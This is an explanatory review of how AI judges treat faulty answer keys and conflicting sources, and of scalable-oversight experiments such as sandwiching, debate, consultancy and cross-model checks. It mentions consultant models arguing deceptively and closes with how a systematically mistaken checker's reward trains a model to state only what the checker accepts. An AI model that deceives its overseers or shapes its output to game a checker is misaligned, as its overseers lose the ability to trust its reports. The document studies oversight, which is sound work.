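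If the rates in the table hold elsewhere, always following the passage produces more right answers than even Claude Opus's own choices when the passage is right in more than 86% of conflicts. For GPT-4o, the threshold is 77%. Without a passage, both models answered less than half of the questions correctly. By the formula for disagreements, a reference with a 5% error rate is right in about 95% of its disagreements with a model that weak, so both models would do better to always follow it.

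In general, the further a passage departed from a model's own answer, the less often the model followed it. From memory, GPT-4o answered that Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives in 1975, when the right year was 1976. When an altered passage gave the year as 1965, GPT-4o answered 1965, but when the passage gave 1899 or 2053, it stayed with 1975. This tendency gives some protection against absurd errors but little against a typing error that turns 1961 into 1963.

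The model was also less likely to follow the passage when it was more confident in its first answer. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence using the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word it writes. For every 10 percentage points of added confidence, the likelihood of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

They turned this into a simple correction that puts the model's confidence in its answer from memory and its confidence in its answer from the passage on a common scale, then keeps the answer with the higher confidence. The published figures imply that GPT-4o then followed wrong passages in about 21% of cases instead of 61%. But it also rejected right passages in favour of its own wrong answer in 17% of cases instead of 4%. Whether the correction helps overall depends, again, on how often the passage is wrong.

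### One false sentence

Later models can be even more deferential. Jeripity Venkata asked models 450 questions, many about films and books, and put one false sentence before each, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 98% of the time.

The models adopted the false answer less often when they had already answered the question in the conversation. In that case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted it 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%. Both also adopted it less often on well-known subjects. GPT-5.5 did so for 95% of the questions about the least-read Wikipedia subjects and 71% of those about the most-read.

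In another version, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer and gave the false sentence in the same message. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer about equally often whether its own answer had been wrong (98.3% of cases) or right (98.2%).

Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. The two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, still followed it 51% and 71% of the time.

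The commercial models can therefore resist a false source, but they usually don't unless asked to. Accepting the source may be reasonable when a user makes a claim and then asks about it, since the user may want the model to take the claim as given. The experiment used only false sentences, so it can't show whether a model told to rely on its memory would also reject true corrections.

### Thirteen judges and a false answer key

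In these experiments the models answered questions themselves. A judge has the narrower task of deciding whether someone else's answer agrees with an answer key. That should be easy even when the key is wrong, because the judge only has to compare two short texts.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested thirteen AI judges on this task. They drew 3,452 questions from four existing sets: general questions from Natural Questions, mostly "who" questions from PopQA, science questions from SciQ, and questions from FreshQA, which include facts that change. For each question they prepared a false key, one sentence that gave the true answer and one that gave the false answer. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and its false key is the actor Bing Russell. That makes four cases to grade:

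| Answer key | Answer to be graded | Verdict counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct |

Some false keys, like this one, were answers to other questions with the same type of answer, here a person's name. GPT-5 wrote others that sounded plausible, such as the claim that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers rather than volcanoes. The researchers dropped any of these plausible keys that one of the judges took to be true.

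Nearly all the judges did well with the true keys. On the science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the true keys to 49.8% with unrelated false ones. A judge that called every answer incorrect would have scored 50%. GPT-4.1 fell from 97.8% to 56.7%, and the open model Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and it lost no more than 3 points on any of the four sets.

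Plausible false keys reduced accuracy less, and GPT-4o was still 77.1% accurate on the science questions. Science was also the hardest subject for most of the judges, perhaps because school science changes little and appears often in training data.

### Evidence that memory is the cause

A judge might have failed because the altered questions confused it, not because it remembered the true answer. To test this, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge, answering on its own, had got wrong according to the original key, and replaced the key with the judge's own answer. On Natural Questions, accuracy was almost the same with the new key as with the original.

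The control shows that replacing a key does not by itself make a judge perform worse. It is weaker evidence for Lee and colleagues' further conclusion that judges favor memory over the key whenever the two conflict. On these questions, the original key contradicted the judge's answer and the replacement matched it. If judges always favored memory, they should have done clearly worse with the original key, but they did about equally well with both.

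They may have had low confidence in those answers and so dropped them more readily, as the models in ClashEval did. Some of the conflicts were also slight. For example, the original key gave "separationism" as the word for separation of church and state, and GPT-4o had answered "secularism". Judges seem to ignore a key when it makes no sense or contradicts something in which they have high confidence, and otherwise to follow it.

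Two other results fit this reading. False keys did more harm when they named a famous person than an obscure one, presumably because the judge had learned enough about the famous person to rule the answer out. In FreshQA, the judges followed false keys most readily on fast-changing facts, where their memory was least reliable. Such a judge would probably accept an outdated encyclopedia's statement that Kemény still runs the Tisza Institute.

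Lee and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the key reduced its loss on the science questions with unrelated keys only from 49 points to 34, and that worked examples made no difference.

### A fault on one view, a merit on the other

Lee and colleagues count a judge as right when it follows a false key. They argue that this is a judge's job, because the accepted answer to a question can change after the judge is trained, and some tests use deliberately untrue answers. GPT-5 is nearly perfect by that standard. But someone who thinks a source can be overruled would want the judge to accept Shere Khan and reject Bing Russell regardless of the key, and would have to reverse both verdicts in the lower half of the table. That would change GPT-5's score with unrelated false keys from 95.3% to 4.7%.

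GPT-4o's 49.8% becomes 50.2%, so it fails on both views. The detailed results show why. For the science questions they give the share of each kind of answer that a judge accepted while it had a false key:

| Judge | Unrelated key: false answer accepted | Unrelated key: true answer accepted | Plausible key: false answer accepted | Plausible key: true answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 15% | 61% | 6% |
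| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 19% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 8% | 100% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 58% | 94% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 15% | 16% | 82% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking version | 94% | 25% | 97% | 6% |

A fully obedient judge would accept every answer that matched a false key and reject every true one. None of the thirteen judges came close to doing the reverse, as a judge that went by the truth would. When GPT-4o disregarded an unrelated key, it usually rejected both the key's answer and the true one. For a question about Mowgli's enemy, it rejected the key's answer, Bing Russell, because he is not Mowgli's enemy, and the true answer, Shere Khan, because it didn't match the key.

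So the disobedience that Lee and colleagues worry about would rarely have helped a model that was right when the key was wrong. Real mistakes in answer keys tend to look sensible, so the plausible keys are the better guide. With those keys, GPT-4o accepted only 6% of the true answers. If the key gave Varga's birth year as 1963, a judge like that would probably mark 1961 incorrect even if it remembered the right year.

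Llama 3.3 70B accepted more of the true answers, partly because it accepts too many answers overall. Even with the *true* key, it passed 16% of the plausible false answers.

Nobody asked these judges to work out whether the key was right, so the results don't show how well they could do it. ClashEval comes closer to a fair test because its models had to accept right passages and resist wrong ones, but they were answering questions, not grading. Lee and colleagues' figures also cover true and false keys, but most of the true keys matched the answer the judge would have given anyway, so there was no conflict. The ideal experiment would give a judge some keys that are wrong where its memory is right and others that are right where its memory is wrong, then score its verdicts against the truth.

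### Reasoning

GPT-5 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o normally doesn't, which suggests that reasoning makes judges more likely to follow the key they are given. The Qwen 3 results partly support this. On the science questions with unrelated keys, the ordinary 30-billion-parameter version lost 49 points and the version trained to reason lost 14. But in the 4-billion-parameter size, the ordinary version lost 44 points and the reasoning version lost 40.

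When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its loss with unrelated keys grew from 49 to 66 points, but its loss with plausible keys on PopQA fell from 11 points to 2. They read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in every case GPT-4o had overridden the key with its own knowledge. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, gave Shere Khan instead, and marked the answer that matched the reference as wrong.

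These results are compatible, because reasoning gives a judge a chance both to recall its instructions and to notice that the key is absurd. Which of these prevails probably depends on the judge's training. GPT-5 and the thinking versions of Qwen differ from the other models in their training as well as in their use of reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training from those of reasoning.

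*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same models, three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. With or without reasoning, sources with impossible statistics influenced the models almost exactly as much as sources with valid ones. The models did discount sources whose methods made no sense, but a judge that reasons longer will not necessarily notice impossible numbers in its reference.

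### Whether newer judges are worse

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) warn in *Task Matters* that the problem may grow as models get stronger. They collected questions with more than one defensible answer and identified the answer each model consistently preferred. One question asks for the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a village where most residents fish, according to one passage, or work in fields such as medicine and engineering, according to another. The researchers then gave the model either a passage that supported the answer it had rejected or an implausible passage, and varied the task it had to perform with that passage.

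When the model only had to copy a sentence out of the passage, conflict between the passage and its memory made little difference. When GPT-5.2 had to answer solely from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its memory. When it had to ignore the passage and give its own view, its accuracy was 89% if the passage agreed with it, 34% if the passage disagreed but was plausible, and 72% if the passage was implausible. So whichever source GPT-5.2 was told to use, the other still influenced its answers.

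Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and two people grade 50 answers against a key. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the people agreed with each other at 0.90 and GPT-4o agreed with them at 0.79. One question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the key was "yes". The answer said yes but also repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

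Neither GPT-5.2 nor any other newer model graded those 50 answers, so the warning is an inference from how GPT-5.2 answers questions. Sun and colleagues base it on two findings. GPT-5.2 had firm answers to more questions than the other models they tested, which would create more conflicts, and it lost the most accuracy when it was supposed to ignore the passage. The first reason is sound, but the second suggests the opposite, because a model that can't ignore a passage is likely to follow a false key rather than override it. The 31-point loss would have been better support, because it occurred when GPT-5.2 failed to stick to the text.

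Lee and colleagues tested judges directly and found that GPT-5 follows nearly any answer key. This does not contradict the results for GPT-5.2, because the tasks differ. Comparing a short answer with a short key is closer to copying a sentence, where conflict did little harm, than to drawing an answer from a whole passage. But one model's behavior does not establish a trend, and neither study gave a false key to GPT-5.2 or any later model. A developer who wants to know how a current judge treats a doubtful key will have to test that judge.

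### Judges that cannot answer the question

A judge may also have no useful memory to compare with the answer key. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. One question is about how a two-year lease on some telephones affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test whose stored answers came from GPT-4. Fifteen of those 40 answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, so the researchers corrected them.

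Six models then answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer. Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judge worked without a key, with its own answer as the key, or with the human solution. Because the judges had also taken the test, Krumdick and colleagues could pick out the questions that each judge had got wrong. On those questions, the judges agreed with the human graders as follows (0 is chance, 1 is perfect):

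| Judge | No key | Its own answer as the key | Human solution as the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a correct key, the judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer. Writing out their own solution first did not make up for the missing key, because that solution was wrong. Even the small Qwen model judged fairly well when given a correct key, and in some comparisons it did better than GPT-4o did without one.

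The last column probably overstates the judge's performance a little. The human graders saw the same solutions as the judge, so any mistake in a solution would have misled both and counted as agreement. But the gap is far too large for that to explain much of it.

A key written by a model also raised agreement, though less than one written by a person. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement across the five judges was 0.46 without a key, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had confirmed as correct, and 0.69 with the human solution. A developer can therefore save work by having a model draft the key, as long as someone who knows the subject checks it.

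Krumdick and colleagues also altered solutions to give wrong results. When the judges used these as the key, agreement dropped to 0.21, lower than with no key. A solution to an unrelated question did not cause this drop, and agreement was 0.50. The judges could evidently detect irrelevant keys but often missed subtly wrong ones.

A wrong key lowered agreement mainly on questions the judges could have answered themselves, from 0.56 to 0.22. On questions they could not answer, agreement was about the same without a key (0.22) as with a wrong one (0.24). Occasionally a judge noticed the mistake, set the key aside and graded the answer correctly. But most of the verdicts that went against a wrong key were plain errors, such as claiming that the answer and the key agreed when they did not.

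### How many correct answers a judge needs

When a judge can't be trusted without an answer key, statistical methods can estimate its bias from a small set of correct labels and then adjust a large number of its verdicts. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half. If experts would otherwise have to check 1,000 answers to measure a new model precisely enough, they would still have to check at least 500.

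The limit applies when a new model is better than every available judge, which is when a developer most wants help. It concerns the accuracy of an overall score, so a judge given more information might still reach better verdicts on single answers.

When an answer key is merely incomplete, giving AI judges extra information can greatly raise the scores they give correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that were marked wrong against a key but that human annotators found factually correct. Judges that saw only the key scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average. Judges that also received relevant facts from a search scored them between 0.65 and 0.78.

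In the same study, judges that went by the key alone wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the key left out acceptable answers. This suggests that a judge could save work by accepting any answer that matches the key and looking for other evidence only when an answer doesn't match. The judge would still accept any answer that repeats a mistake in the key.

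## Whether a less informed judge can be helped to the right verdict

When a judge has no answer key, the help it needs depends on what it is missing. Suppose a parish register in Szeged records Varga's birth. A checker who has never seen the register lacks the text, and an assistant could supply it by copying out one line. That line wouldn't help a checker who has the register open but can't read Hungarian. This checker lacks a skill and has to trust somebody's translation.

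Experiments on scalable oversight often don't distinguish a judge who hasn't seen a text from one who can't understand it. Several of the most encouraging results come from hiding a text from the judge, so they provide little evidence about judges who could read the text but not follow it.

### A model between novices and experts

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test oversight methods before models surpass everyone. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than novices but worse than experts. The novices try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only grade the results at the end. Researchers call this design sandwiching. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical text.

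Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simple version with stored answers in place of the experts. Participants could chat freely with an assistant that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which covers subjects from school level to professional training, and mostly lacked the knowledge needed. The other group answered questions from QuALITY about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the text. Everyone answered 100 four-option questions with the assistant and another 100 without it.

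| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked plainly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The figures exclude one of the five people in each of the two groups. Those two people scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, so they were not really novices. But excluding them also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

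On the exam questions, people may have beaten the model without judging its answers well. Someone who scores 57% on four-option questions could know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they copied the model whenever they didn't know the answer, and the model got 57% of those questions right, they would score 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 75.5%. The participants scored 75%. This estimate is generous, because people don't know exactly which of their answers are right and the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. On the story questions, the same method predicts 72%, but the participants scored 77%.

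Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suspect the same habit. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment, but there was none on the story questions. Hard questions may have led to longer conversations, so cross-examining the model may not have done any harm. If people gained mainly by knowing things the model didn't, the gain will shrink as models learn those things.

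The participants who worked on the stories had a better way to check. They asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for that quotation in the story. The assistant pointed them to the right page, and they could tell from the text whether the answer was right.

Participants with the exam questions had nothing comparable, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Their combined votes reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do for a model that was truly more capable than its overseers. The feedback seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the work to the second.

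### Debates about a hidden text

Julian Michael and colleagues used the same kind of story questions to test debate in their 2023 paper *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers before a judge who had not read it. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which one person who has read the story argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

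A year later Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges who had not seen the story answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 48% and 76%.

Debaters in both experiments could quote the story. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a program compared each quotation with the hidden text and showed the judge whether it matched. The judge therefore had a reference, but only the passages the debaters chose to show. Debate is a sensible way to choose those passages, because a debater who leaves out one that weakens their case can expect the opponent to quote it. Debate closes the first kind of gap, where the judge lacks a text.

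A genuine quotation from a short story is always sound evidence for the answer, because the story can't be wrong about its own events. But an encyclopedia can be wrong about Varga, so a debater arguing for 1963 could quote her entry word for word, and the program would confirm the quotation. The debater arguing for 1961 would need her birth certificate to be in the collection too.

The comparison with consultancy also makes debate look stronger than it may be in practice. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, because the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so their accuracy fell as the consultants improved. This is a valid concern about a model that tries to deceive, but a model in ordinary use normally gives the answer it favours. If that answer is right 75%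 of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 75%. Researchers call this arrangement open consultancy, and it is much harder for debate to beat.

### Debates without a hidden text

In their 2024 paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weak models as judges of stronger ones on a wide range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy throughout when the researchers assigned the sides. Judges clearly did better with debate than alone when they lacked a text that the debaters had, but the results were mixed on tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics.

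Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which side to argue. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges who heard a debate in that setup did no better overall than judges who heard only the model's case. The debate judges did better when the model was wrong and worse when it was right. If a model is right three times in four, a method raises overall accuracy only if it gains more than three percentage points on the model's wrong answers for every point it loses on the right ones. Someone who mainly wants to catch dangerous mistakes may accept a smaller gain.

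More capable judges also do better in debates, but that is weak evidence that debate helps them. Recchia and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Engels and colleagues in which stronger judges reached better verdicts but stronger debaters made no difference. The questions were equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers before the debate.

People in real disputes also bring their own beliefs, which they don't have about a story they have never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges were more accurate when two AI models argued opposite sides than when they heard from only one. Judging such claims is closer to everyday fact-checking than answering questions about a story. But scientists had already studied these subjects at length,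 and the researchers needed an accepted verdict on each claim to measure accuracy.

### When the judge already trusts the model

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. They tried two simple methods on questions where the judges lacked specialist knowledge.

The researchers recruited 192 people online for the first experiment. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants got 55% right on their own. They then questioned GPT-3.5 but could not consult any other source. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, but the participants knew only that it was right most of the time. Half of them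 first read one AI-written argument for each option, which amounts to a single-round debate.

After the conversation, the participants were right 71% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied the model's direct answers. The published counts imply that they were right on about 82% of the questions where the model's direct answer was correct, and 38% of those where it was wrong.

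Even the 38% overstates how often participants caught the model out. It is 72 of 192 conversations, and in 20 of those the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, about a fifth of the 192, participants caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer by questioning it from several angles. They would have no contradictions to find if the model were consistently wrong.

The opposing arguments made people less inclined to follow the model and improved their accuracy when it was wrong. Overall, people who read the arguments scored 73% and those who didn't scored 69%, a difference too small to establish a general benefit. Offering a £6 bonus made no detectable difference either.

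The second experiment gave the judges better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each worked through 48 questions from the same fields, searching the web for about 20 minutes per question. The basic pay was $840. Before they searched, they saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help people check its answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and the list included looking up the exact meaning of each.

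The lists did not help. People who had them scored 73% and people without them 74%. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful. Another ten people who searched without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%.

The spread of the scores is more informative than the averages. Of the ten people who worked alone, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answer, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points in this group, compared with 4 and 6 points in the groups that saw the answer, whose averages were close to the model's own 75%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is the pattern one would expect if both good and poor judges followed the model.

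After searching, both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the part of the study that offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirmed some true detail in the model's reasoning may have counted it as support for the conclusion. However, an unbiased reader can also become more confident in a wrong answer if the evidence that is easiest to find supports that answer. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

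Recchia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract checkable facts from its answers, run them through an adapted version of SAFE and then reach a verdict. This was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly. In a legal problem, every statement of the law can be correct while the conclusion misapplies it, and a search that confirms the statements won't reveal the mistake.

These results fit a wider pattern. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite, covered 106 experiments with teams of people and AI systems. The teams usually outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

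### Another model's surprise

A developer can also ask whether a second model finds an answer surprising. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, let one model answer a question and had a second model read the answer. If the second model gives the answer's *T* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, its surprise is

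1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T)^(1/*T*).

In their example, one model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Suppose the year is a single token and the second model assigns "1941" a probability of 80% and "1942" a probability of 1%. Its surprise would be 1.25 for the right answer and 100 for the wrong one. The method needs no answer key, and the second model doesn't have to write anything.

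The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer causes more surprise than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 50% of the time for a useless signal. On MMLU, the average over 15 pairs of models was 73%, compared with just under 60% for a signal based on the first model's own uncertainty. The first model can have little uncertainty about a wrong answer, but that answer may still surprise a second model with different training.

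Gorbett and Jana conclude that on MMLU a peer from another family of models can check answers as well as a much stronger model. Across their pairs, the checker's signal did not depend detectably on how much more accurate the checker was than the model it checked. But the peers are matched by size and can still differ in knowledge. In the best of these pairs, Qwen read OLMo's answers. Both have about 7 billion parameters, but Qwen got 72% of the questions right and OLMo 56%.

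A stronger checker did help on TriviaQA, where the models answered open questions instead of choosing from a list. The signal averaged 78% for pairs with a large difference in accuracy and 59% for pairs with a small one. When Qwen checked answers from Mistral, a model within one point of its own accuracy, the signal fell to 42%, worse than chance. The researchers attribute this to shared gaps in knowledge, which lead both models to judge the same wrong answers plausible.

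No pair had a second model that was less informed than the first, so the experiment doesn't cover a checker with less knowledge than the model it checks. All the models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

The researchers also tried asking the second model outright whether an answer was correct, but its replies were barely better than chance on MMLU, at 52%. When they had it solve school mathematics problems itself and compared its answers with the first model's, the signal reached 90%, against 62% for surprise. This takes more computing time, but it is clearly the better check for mathematics.

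### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sometimes no single person can answer a question, but several people can each rule out some of the possible answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

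Each question has *K* options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick an option at random and ask its specialist whether it is the answer. If the specialist says no, they check whether the model chose that option. Let *q* be the share of these questions on which the model avoided the excluded option. A model that is right always avoids it. A model that is wrong has chosen one of *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has excluded one of those at random, so the two coincide with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *A* is the model's accuracy, then 1 − *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), and therefore

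*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the excluded one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

To match the precision of a given number of full answers, however, a developer needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many exclusions. That is about four times as many in the example above, but 71 times as many for a model with 20% accuracy on questions with 16 options. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem on a test in which the model had to assign Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries. On the small version of that test, the estimate from exclusions was 11%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points.

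The method did well on easier material. With 300 exclusions on a set of medical exam questions, the average estimate of GPT-5-nano's score was 92.7%, the same as its score on the full answer key. The researchers also used exclusions to guide a program that designs AI agents, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

But they generated all the exclusions from known answers, so none contained a specialist's mistake. Real specialists' mistakes would distort the estimate. If specialists wrongly excluded the right answer in one out of ten cases where they should have confirmed it, a perfect model on four-option questions would appear to score 90%. The method also estimates only an average, so a developer could learn that a model is right about 70% of the time but not which answers are correct.

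### Judging research proposals

Nobody can look up whether a research plan is good, so the best available reference is often expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research plans experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic, where two of the three authors work, wants to know whether AI could take over part of AI safety research.

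Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. They scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only preferences held with strong confidence. Some of the early disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal.

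Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where one confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimated that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other single researcher had read both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, other researchers agreed 83% of the time.

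Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, matched the researchers' preference in 60% of pairs, barely above chance. Luck could explain this score, because if all 19 models had guessed on 92 independent pairs, the top score would have averaged around 60%. But more reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, and by the same amount when it scored one proposal at a time, so its result may not be luck alone. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

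Part of the failure had little to do with research judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but only 18 pairs were suitable for this comparison. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, published in October 2026 by the American research institute Ai2, similarly found that small changes in the set-up could produce very different verdicts.

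Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so the answer key records what researchers prefer, and the 77% does not measure how often they were right. A model that saw a flaw they had all missed would lose a point. The researchers also had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

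*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoided the problem by scoring results instead of opinions. Models and human experts designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI development, and the same coding agent ran them all. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half the compute, though with only eight tasks the true advantage could be anywhere from slight to fourfold.

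The two tests measure different skills, so Opus 5.5 may be good at designing experiments but poor at choosing between safety proposals. But *TasteVal* can show that a model is better than the experts, which a test built on their preferences can't do.

### When nobody holds the answer

Sandwiching works only while experts know more than the model. Once the model knows more than they do, researchers can test an oversight method on easier questions and hope that it also works on harder ones. Recchia and colleagues therefore want experiments that make the questions progressively harder, to see where each method starts to fail.

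Mistakes in the experts' answer key can hide a method's success. If 5% of the key is wrong, a method that leads judges to the true answer 97% of the time would match the key only about 92% of the time. An experiment scored against the key can't show that a judge has correctly answered a question the experts got wrong unless somebody rechecks the disputed answers.

One partial solution is to use questions about the future. Judges could hear two models argue about the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet, give a verdict, and later check it against the result. Nobody would need to know the answer in advance, and neither model could win by quoting a document that contains it.

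That would not cover a model's memory of an obscure fact whose records have disappeared. Researchers could imitate such cases by choosing documented facts and keeping the documents from the judges. The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues came close, since its participants had no source except the model, but they could still reason about the law or the grammar of Lojban. A judge checking a birth year would have nothing to reason from. These experiments did not test whether any judge could tell a model that remembers the year 1961 from one that has made it up.

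## What a model learns from a mistaken checker

Developers can use a checker's verdicts to train a model as well as to grade it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one question and the checker gives each a score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. After thousands of questions, the model tends to write whatever the checker accepts.

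Random errors do limited damage. If a checker wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, with no pattern, true claims still get a higher reward than false ones on average, and the model just needs more examples to learn the difference. But a checker that rejects every claim missing from an encyclopedia makes a systematic error, and a model can learn that pattern.

Suppose a claim earns +1 if the reference supports it and −1 if it doesn't, while leaving it out earns 0. Let *p* be the probability that the model assigns to the claim, and *c* the probability that the reference documents a true claim of that kind. Assume that the reference never supports a false claim. The claim then earns +1 with probability *pc* and −1 otherwise, so its expected reward is

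*pc* − (1 − *pc*) = 2*pc* − 1.

Stating the claim pays only if *pc* is more than one half. With invented probabilities, three claims about Varga come out like this:

| Claim | *p* | *c* | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varga is a chemist | 99% | 95% | +0.88 |
| She was born in Szeged | 60% | 90% | +0.08 |
| She heads the Tisza Institute | 95% | 40% | −0.24 |

The model gets more reward for guessing her birthplace than for naming her post, even though it is nearly certain of the post. If *c* is below one half, a claim isn't worth stating, however certain the model is of it. Training on many such rewards pushes the model towards stating well-documented facts and omitting the rest, without the model having to calculate any of this.

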